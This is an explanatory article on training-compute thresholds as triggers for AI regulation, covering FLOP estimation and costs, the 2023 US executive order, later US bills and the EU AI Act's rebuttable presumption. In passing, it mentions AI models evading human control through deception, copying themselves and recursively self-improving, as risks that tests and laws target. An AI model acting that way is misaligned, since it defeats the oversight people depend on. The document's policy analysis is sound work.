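# Training-compute thresholds as triggers for AI regulation

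## Training compute and the argument for using it as a legal trigger

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. A company that uses more than that amount to train an AI model takes on duties that other developers do not have. It may have to notify a government, test the model for dangerous abilities or publish a safety plan. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first such threshold, at 10^26 operations. The European Union chose 10^25 the following year, and California chose 10^26 in 2025.

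Lawmakers worry about the harm a model could do, but nobody can measure that directly, least of all before the model exists. These laws use training compute as a proxy because it can be measured. The main dispute about them is whether the proxy is good enough to justify legal obligations.

### What the number counts

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer repeatedly runs text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters a little. This mostly involves multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to make a model.

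A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, stands for operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the NVIDIA A100, a previous-generation AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. If it runs at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in total. (At the same speed, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25.) *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. A threshold on the total applies however long the training takes, so a small cluster that runs for a year can cross the same line as a large one that runs for a month. Biden's order also set a threshold in operations per second, which applied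 to computing clusters and not to models.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything that follows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes several rounds of it, in which Meta tuned its model to follow instructions, match human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes computation. A single answer takes very little, but for a model with hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. The American and European thresholds count the operations used to make a model, not those used to answer its users.

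There is no agreed standard for counting training compute, and the largest open question is how to treat post-training. The EU AI Act counts the compute used for everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, that post-training adds little to the total (usually about 1 percent, and up to 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that companies fine-tune the same model so many times that recounting for each version would be a heavy burden. They also report that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so they would allow for these gains when choosing the threshold and testing the model. This works as long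 as post-training uses little compute, and their percentages date from 2024.

### Estimating a model's total

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Two are the multiplication and addition each parameter takes part in when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, another four. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this figure as the standard approximation for a range of openly available models.

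Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 release, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure the Llama Team reports. That is nearly four times the European threshold and less than two-fifths of the American one.

The formula gives a slightly low count. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one sequence of 8,192 tokens passing through this same model in training. That is about 2.65 × 10^12 per token, 9 percent more than the formula's 2.43 × 10^12. Most of the gap comes from the computation that relates the tokens in a sequence to one another, which the formula leaves out. The gap doesn't matter for a model far from a threshold, but it could decide which side of the European line a model at 9.5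 × 10^24 falls on.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on any given token, and *ÜberWeb* counts only those active parameters when estimating training compute. Such a model can therefore have a very large total number of parameters but modest training compute.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 training operations for OpenAI's GPT-3, about a thirtieth of the European threshold, and 2.5 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM, a quarter of it. A model's size is a poor guide to its training compute, because the amount of training text matters just as much. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. *ÜberWeb* gives its total as 1.7 × 10^24 operations, more than five times GPT-3's.

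### Chip-hours and dollars

To turn operations into money, one needs the chip's top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice (called utilisation) and the hourly price:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (top speed × utilisation × 3,600)

NVIDIA gives the top speed of its H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, 40 percent utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. A cluster of 16,000 chips, about the size of the one Meta used, would reach the European threshold in about 18 days and the American one in six months.

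Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a similar calculation in 2024 in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed the same chip, utilisation and price but 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed and so halves the cost, to $6.9 million for 10^25 operations and $69 million for 10^26. He then multiplied both figures by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave about $10 million and $104 million.

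These estimates can be checked against Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, according to the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), whose tables include later models. The formula with 16-bit numbers predicts 27 million. Clark's 8-bit assumptions predict 13 million, or 20 million with his allowance for failures, so the 16-bit estimate is closer, at least for this model.

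| Assumptions | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, $2 per hour | 7.0 million chip-hours, $14 million | 70 million chip-hours, $140 million |
| Clark: H100, 8-bit, 40% utilisation, $2 per hour | 3.5 million chip-hours, $6.9 million | 35 million chip-hours, $69 million |
| Clark: A100, 16-bit, 60% utilisation, $0.80 per hour | 15 million chip-hours, $12 million | 150 million chip-hours, $119 million |
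| Scaled from the hours for Llama 3.1 405B, $2 per hour | 8.1 million chip-hours, $16 million | 81 million chip-hours, $162 million |

These figures cover only chip rental for one training run, not salaries, experiments or data, and the full cost can be several times higher. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. Pistillo and colleagues, who report his remark, describe 10^26 operations as roughly five times GPT-4's training compute. On the first set of assumptions above, GPT-4's training run alone would have cost about $28 million.

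Clark predicted that, because of the tenfold gap, the EU would end up regulating far more companies and models than it had expected. Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, he wrote, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral.

### Where the proposal came from

Proposals to single out the most advanced models came before proposals to identify them by counting the operations used in training. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or weapons design, and for any tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. They expected the danger to concentrate at the "frontier", meaning models that roughly match or exceed the best existing ones in capability and differ from other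 models in scale, design or behaviour. They suggested that in a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. Their definition of the frontier includes no numerical threshold, and a regulator would struggle to apply it to a model that does not exist yet.

Two months later, in July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed a whole regulatory system. The paper, written by a group from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards. One option was to require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one. Under a licensing system, developers have to know in advance whether they need a licence, so an appendix discussed how to define these models in law. The group wrote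 that a definition should cover only models that there is good reason to think dangerous, and that a developer should be able to apply it before training starts. They knew of no rigorous method that met both requirements.

One of the paper's several options is to treat any broadly trained model that uses more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The paper argues that this rule is simple and objective, that a developer could work out beforehand whether it applies, and that anyone able to pay for that much compute could probably afford to comply. It also identifies two problems. Better algorithms would make models below the threshold more capable every year, so the paper suggests lowering the threshold over time according to a formula. A developer could also openly release a model from just below the threshold, and someone else could then train it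 past the threshold. For that case, the paper suggests some minimal rules for open models with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

The appendix also considers an alternative in which regulators take the most capable model that tests have shown to be safe and regulate only models that go beyond it. This threshold would move as knowledge grew. But a new model trained with less compute than the safe one might still be more dangerous because of a better algorithm or better data, and a regulator would need sensitive technical details to tell.

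The group made no firm recommendation and called none of the options fully satisfying. They also used 10^26 operations as the level below which a blanket exemption might reassure small and academic developers. The claim that models below this level can be left alone is weaker than the claim that models above it may be dangerous, and the appendix supports the weaker claim better. It estimates that 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million or more, but gives no evidence that danger begins there. Biden's executive order used the same figure three months later.

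The fuller academic defence of compute thresholds came after governments had begun to act. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, noted in 2024 that there was little scholarship on a tool regulators were already using. They argued that training compute was the best available measure for initially selecting models for closer examination, but that it should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. They were partly answering Sara Hooker, a listed contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation* who had since questioned compute as a proxy for risk. Pistillo and colleagues reached much the same position as Heim and Koessler from a legal perspective. They added that compute could matter in court even without a threshold. In a negligence case, for instance, a judge might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer could have foreseen harm.

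### The argument in five premises

The argument in these papers consists of five claims. If all five are true, a compute threshold is a sensible way to decide which models to examine more closely.

*Compute predicts capability.* Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used in training and a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. More compute, divided sensibly between parameters and data, lowers the loss, and models with a lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. A developer who trains with less compute to stay below a legal threshold will therefore get a weaker model than the same methods would otherwise produce. However, methods improve, so a fixed number of operations yields more capability each year.

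*Capability predicts risk.* A model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. People also rely more heavily on capable models and use them in more places, so a failure can do more harm. But a specialised model for biology or chemistry can be dangerous even if it was trained with very little compute, and the harm a general model does depends a great deal on who uses it and how well society can defend itself.

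A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before the run ends. Large runs are so expensive that companies set the size of the model and the amount of data in advance, and anyone can calculate the total compute from those two figures. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model, which a test of the finished model would come too late to trigger. The forecast depends on a clear rule for what to count, and later fine-tuning, by the developer or somebody else, can add to the total.

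Outsiders can check training compute. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so their records show roughly how much computation a customer has bought, and they can report it without seeing the customer's data or model design. Researchers have also proposed building mechanisms into chips to verify a developer's claims. However, billing records don't show which model the computation was used for, and a developer can split its work across several providers or countries.

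A threshold of 10^26 operations affects few developers. A training run that large costs roughly $100 million, so the threshold spares university groups and most start-ups and falls on companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold reaches smaller and smaller companies.

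That last concern has now entered American politics. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 operations, saying it would burden smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the leading models used around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the cutoff. When Pistillo and colleagues wrote, no known model had passed 10^26.

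Even defenders of the proxy do not claim that it is precise. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each link is imperfect, and the errors build up. To take invented numbers, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler accept this imprecision because the alternatives that track risk more closely are harder to use early on. Capability tests need a finished or partly trained model, and nobody can count a model's users before its release. They also argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and less final the duties that depend on it should be. On that view, someone can accept all five premises and still object to a law that attaches heavy obligations to the compute figure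 alone.

### The main thresholds in December 2026

The thresholds adopted so far differ in both their level and what they trigger. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the main American example in force. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state. On November 18, 2026, the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which John Bailey compares with California's in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

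There is no federal statute yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | What crossing it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The developer must report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
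| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | The model would have come under the bill's safety rules | The governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | The model counts as a frontier model; the heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue | In force |
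| US federal cutoff that Sacks criticised (2026) | 10^25 FLOP | Safety rules would apply | Proposal only |

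## A threshold that triggers reporting: the 2023 US executive order

The lightest duty a compute threshold can trigger is reporting. A developer above the threshold must tell the government certain facts, but doesn't need permission to train or release a model and doesn't have to pass a test. A badly chosen threshold therefore does limited damage. The developer of a harmless model above it has some extra paperwork, and officials know as much about a dangerous model below it as they would without the rule. Of the duties a threshold can trigger, reporting best fits Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should bring only light duties.

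President Biden signed the first rule of this kind, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. In section 4.2, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster.

### The tests in section 4.2

The reporting duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The definition, reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2023), covers models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. Such a model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

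A developer can't apply that definition before training. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and he set numerical thresholds to apply in the meantime.

The order set the reporting threshold for most models at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Chips can do some of the arithmetic on whole numbers, and a developer could have argued that those operations did not count if the order had left out the word "integer". The order had no rule on whether compute used for later fine-tuning counted toward the total.

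The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was much narrower than its definition of a dual-use foundation model. CNAS gave GPT-4 as an example of the models the order was meant to cover, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, training GPT-4 took only about a fifth of that many operations.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data (the letter codes of DNA, RNA and proteins), the threshold was 10^23 operations. This lower figure reflected a worry that a small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100 chip, 10^23 operations take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost $140,000, which a start-up or a well-funded university group can afford. At least one company, the start-up EvolutionaryScale, passed this threshold while the order was in force. In June 2024 it announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations.

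The order's threshold for computing clusters was based on speed rather than total operations. It covered clusters that had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, were housed in a single data centre, and were connected by a network carrying more than 100 gigabits per second. The last two conditions excluded machines too scattered or too slowly connected to train one model together efficiently.

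The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depended on which top speed one used, and the order did not specify. It takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or about 51,000 at their 8-bit speed. NVIDIA also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, and at the 8-bit version of that speed about 25,000 chips would be enough. Meta's cluster of 16,000 was too small at any of these speeds.

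A cluster that just meets the cluster threshold would need about 12 days at top speed to perform 10^26 operations, the model threshold, or 29 days at 40 percent utilisation. The government would therefore have learned from cluster reports which companies could train a model above 10^26 operations within about a month. A company with a smaller cluster could still reach 10^26 operations by running it for longer.

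Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models. For this rule, a model counted as large only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the size described above.

### What companies had to report

Developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from intruders. They also had to report who owned and held a model's weights (its trained parameters) and how those weights were protected from theft.

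They also had to hand over the results of red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. Cluster owners had to report only the location and computing power of each cluster.

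Biden could impose these requirements without a new law because he relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. The Act lets the government demand information from companies about their production, and anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department already used this power to survey defence suppliers, and in early 2024 it sent a survey to AI companies. The Act treats the answers as confidential, so the public did not learn what the companies reported.

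In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) would have added AI to the department's existing regulations on industrial surveys. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

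The draft changed some of Biden's interim tests. It raised the network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also excluded advertised computing speeds that depend on skipping zeros, which settled one of the ambiguities in the cluster test. It had no separate threshold for biological models.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. Some people still objected to the basic design. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, Omaar (2024) opposed the use of computing thresholds. The department never issued a final rule.

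### Why 10^26, and whether anyone crossed it

The order gives no reason for the number, which *Frontier AI Regulation* had already used as an example. No model at the time exceeded it, so the requirement would first apply to the next generation or the one after. This suits a reporting rule, whose main value is early notice. It also meant that the government could set the number without showing that any model above it was dangerous.

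No developer publicly acknowledged training a general model with more than 10^26 operations while the order was in force. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had exceeded this threshold, but xAI released the model in February 2025, about four weeks after the order was revoked. Companies also had to report ongoing and planned training, so some may have confidentially reported runs of this size earlier.

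### The revocation

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, with Executive Order 14148, which also revoked many of Biden's other orders. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's AI order and undo anything that conflicted with his own policy.

The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect reports, along with the interim thresholds for models, biological models and clusters. It also removed one of the two main legal bases that *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, identifies for the proposed quarterly reporting rule. The revocation did not change the other, the Defense Production Act. Because a reporting duty like this needs no new statute, a president can impose it quickly and the next president can remove it in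 a day.

In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the Commerce Department applied the order's threshold more strictly. It issued rules that would have required a licence to export the weights of certain unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rules outlasted the order by a few months, and the department announced in May that it would withdraw them.

### Voluntary federal oversight in 2026

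The Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service), the order creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands voluntary oversight of them for national security, without creating a licensing system or requiring clearance before release.

Outsiders could not be sure which models the category covered. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still uncertain what would count as a frontier model and whether the arrangement was really voluntary. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Unless a framework is published, competitors and the press cannot tell whether its rules apply to a given developer.

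The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading companies signed on September 29, 2026, doesn't need a compute threshold to define whom it covers, because it is a set of voluntary commitments by named companies. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. But the commitments don't cover a new developer, however large its models, until it agrees to them, and breaking them is not against the law.

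Reporting is also coming back in another form. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met in October and commissioned work on ways to report incidents. Incident reports are made after something has gone wrong, whereas Biden's order called for information about a large training run before it was finished.

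The administration may have more control than the word "voluntary" implies. Hashim and colleagues write that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released, would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

### The scope of the FRONTIER Act

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a heavier duty than the order's reporting requirement, a compulsory Department of Energy evaluation programme for developers above a compute threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes daily fines for noncompliance and a ban on releasing models that had not gone through the programme.

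The most detailed federal definition of scope is in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in July 2026. It uses the threshold from Biden's order, 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which is ten times the threshold Anthropic has proposed for a federal law. Under the bill, the total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, whereas Biden's order did not specify how to treat post-training. The bill does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts.

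The compute figure alone puts a developer in the lowest of three tiers. The upper two also depend on money, which the bill measures over the preceding 36 months and across a company's affiliates. The description of duties below draws on the bill and a *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
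| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

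The lowest tier is close to Biden's reporting duty, except that some of the reports are public. But the compute figure also determines which models are subject to the bill's strongest power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model on finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. The Secretary could not do this to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if tests showed it was just as dangerous.

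Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though *Frontier AI Regulation* had treated these as a reason to lower the threshold. Biden's order let the Commerce Department raise or lower its thresholds.

In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself.

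The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The revised bill sets a federal minimum and leaves stronger state laws in place, so a state that considered 10^26 too high could presumably set a lower threshold for developers in its jurisdiction.

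## A threshold that creates a presumption: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and the duties above it are heavier, including safety testing and risk management. But the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that those duties should not apply, because the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. This means that once one fact is proved, the authorities must treat another as true until someone shows otherwise. Courts in many countries, for instance, will presume that a person who has been missing for years is dead, but will drop the presumption if the person turns up. Under the AI Act, the authorities must presume that a model above the threshold is among the most capable in the world.

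### High-impact capabilities

The extra duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The rules for this category are in *Article 51* and *Article 52* of the Act. A model belongs to the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, for example to public health or security, that arise specifically from such capabilities.

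This definition is relative. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply the rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. The Commission writes that it expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change over time, but the 10^25 figure stays fixed until amended. If the leading models are now trained with around 10^27 operations, as David Sacks said in November 2026, the Act presumes that a model trained with a hundredth of their compute matches them. A developer can rebut the presumption for a single model, and the Commission can change the threshold for all models.

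### A model just above the threshold

Suppose a company plans a language model called Alder, with 100 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × (1.8 × 10^13), or 1.08 × 10^25 operations. The Commission expects the company to make this estimate before the main pre-training run begins. Because the result is above the threshold, the company must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. In the notice, the company gives the compute to two significant figures (1.1 × 10^25) and explains how it made the estimate.

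The company can use the same notice to argue that Alder is an exception. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It should supply test results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture and training data. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Alder exceeds it by only 8 percent and would probably trail the best models of late 2026 by a wide margin, so the company would have a reasonable case. Its case would have been weaker in early 2024, when GPT-4, with roughly twice Alder's compute, was still among the leading models.

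The company can't get an exemption by promising good safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. But safeguards can help the company fulfil its duties.

Submitting a rebuttal doesn't suspend the duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so a company with a good case may have to start complying while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the company learns of the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the company a draft decision and hear its reply.

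### A model just below the threshold

Suppose another company trains Birch, which is the same size as Alder but is trained on only 15 trillion tokens. Its total is 9.0 × 10^24 operations, so the company has nothing to report. But the company must keep monitoring the total, because the Commission treats its later work on Birch, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Birch might still be as capable as the leading models, perhaps because its developer found a better training method. It would then have high-impact capabilities by definition, whatever its compute. But the Commission's guidelines currently recognise only two triggers for notification: the 10^25 threshold and a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Birch's developer would therefore not have to notify the Commission, and somebody else would have to discover how capable the model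 was.

The Commission can designate a model like Birch as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, covering the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, test results and autonomy, reach among businesses, and number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The criteria are reproduced in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

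The extra duties would begin when Birch's developer learned of the designation. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons. If Alder's developer failed to send its notice, the Commission could designate Alder too, but the duties would apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, and the company could face a fine.

Designation lets European officials act on a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. The American FRONTIER Act would not let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. However, designation gives no early warning, because the Commission has to find out about the model by some other means.

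### What counts towards the total

The Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute. As a general rule, the Commission tells developers to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes any computation that directly adjusts the parameters, in pre-training or fine-tuning. Computation used to generate synthetic training data also counts, unless that data is publicly accessible. Developers must include the computation for synthetic data they discard, so one that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the computation for all 100.

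This rule could move Birch over the threshold. Suppose its developer used another model with 100 billion parameters to generate 6 trillion tokens of private synthetic data and put the best 1 trillion into Birch's training set. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on one. Generating the data would therefore add 2 × 10^11 × (6 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 operations, bringing Birch's total to 1.02 × 10^25. Under the current guidelines, the developer could leave out this amount if the synthetic data were publicly available, because the Commission says such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

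Developers can leave out computation they spend only on testing a model, on failed experiments whose results they discard, or on research that helps only by teaching the engineers something. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, and the developer need not count the computation used to train the parent. The smaller model can therefore benefit from a very large training run that is not fully counted in its total.

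The guidelines let providers estimate training compute either from chip use or from model size and the number of training tokens. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic makes training faster but doesn't reduce the total.

An estimate need only be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If Birch's developer estimated 9.0 × 10^24 operations, the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 and still fall within that margin. The margin helps a company forecasting a training run, but near 10^25 two honest developers with identical models could reach opposite conclusions about whether they must notify.

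### The lower threshold for general-purpose models

The guidelines also use compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission will usually treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. This figure is only an indicator. A model trained with 10^24 operations to play chess or forecast the weather doesn't qualify, and neither does one that can only transcribe speech, even though it produces text.

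The Commission chose 10^23 operations because developers use roughly that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. In its own examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took only 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because it was trained on far more text. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly adjusts the parameters, so generating synthetic data doesn't count toward the threshold.

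Alder and Birch are both far above this figure. Their developers must document how they built the models, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts many openly released models from the documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk.

### The one-third rule

The Commission treats a company that adapts someone else's model as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, only if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, an indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

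If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Original training compute | Modification must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | 9.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Alder | 1.08 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 1.3 × 10^25 |
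| Model with systemic risk, compute unknown | Unknown | about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | Unknown | about 3.3 × 10^22 |

At the 16-bit H100 prices used earlier, a company would have to spend about $18 million on compute to become the provider of a modified Llama 3.1 405B. Ordinary fine-tuning costs far less. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion, but it expected the number to grow as companies used more compute to modify models.

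If the original model poses systemic risk, the Act presumes that the new provider's version does too. That provider must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties, but its documentation only has to cover the modification.

A company that starts from a model below 10^25 operations must add the original compute to its own. Suppose a company spends 3.1 × 10^24 operations on modifying Birch. That is slightly more than a third of Birch's training compute, so the company becomes a provider, and the combined total of 1.21 × 10^25 brings the new model under the presumption. *Frontier AI Regulation* raises this case as a concern.

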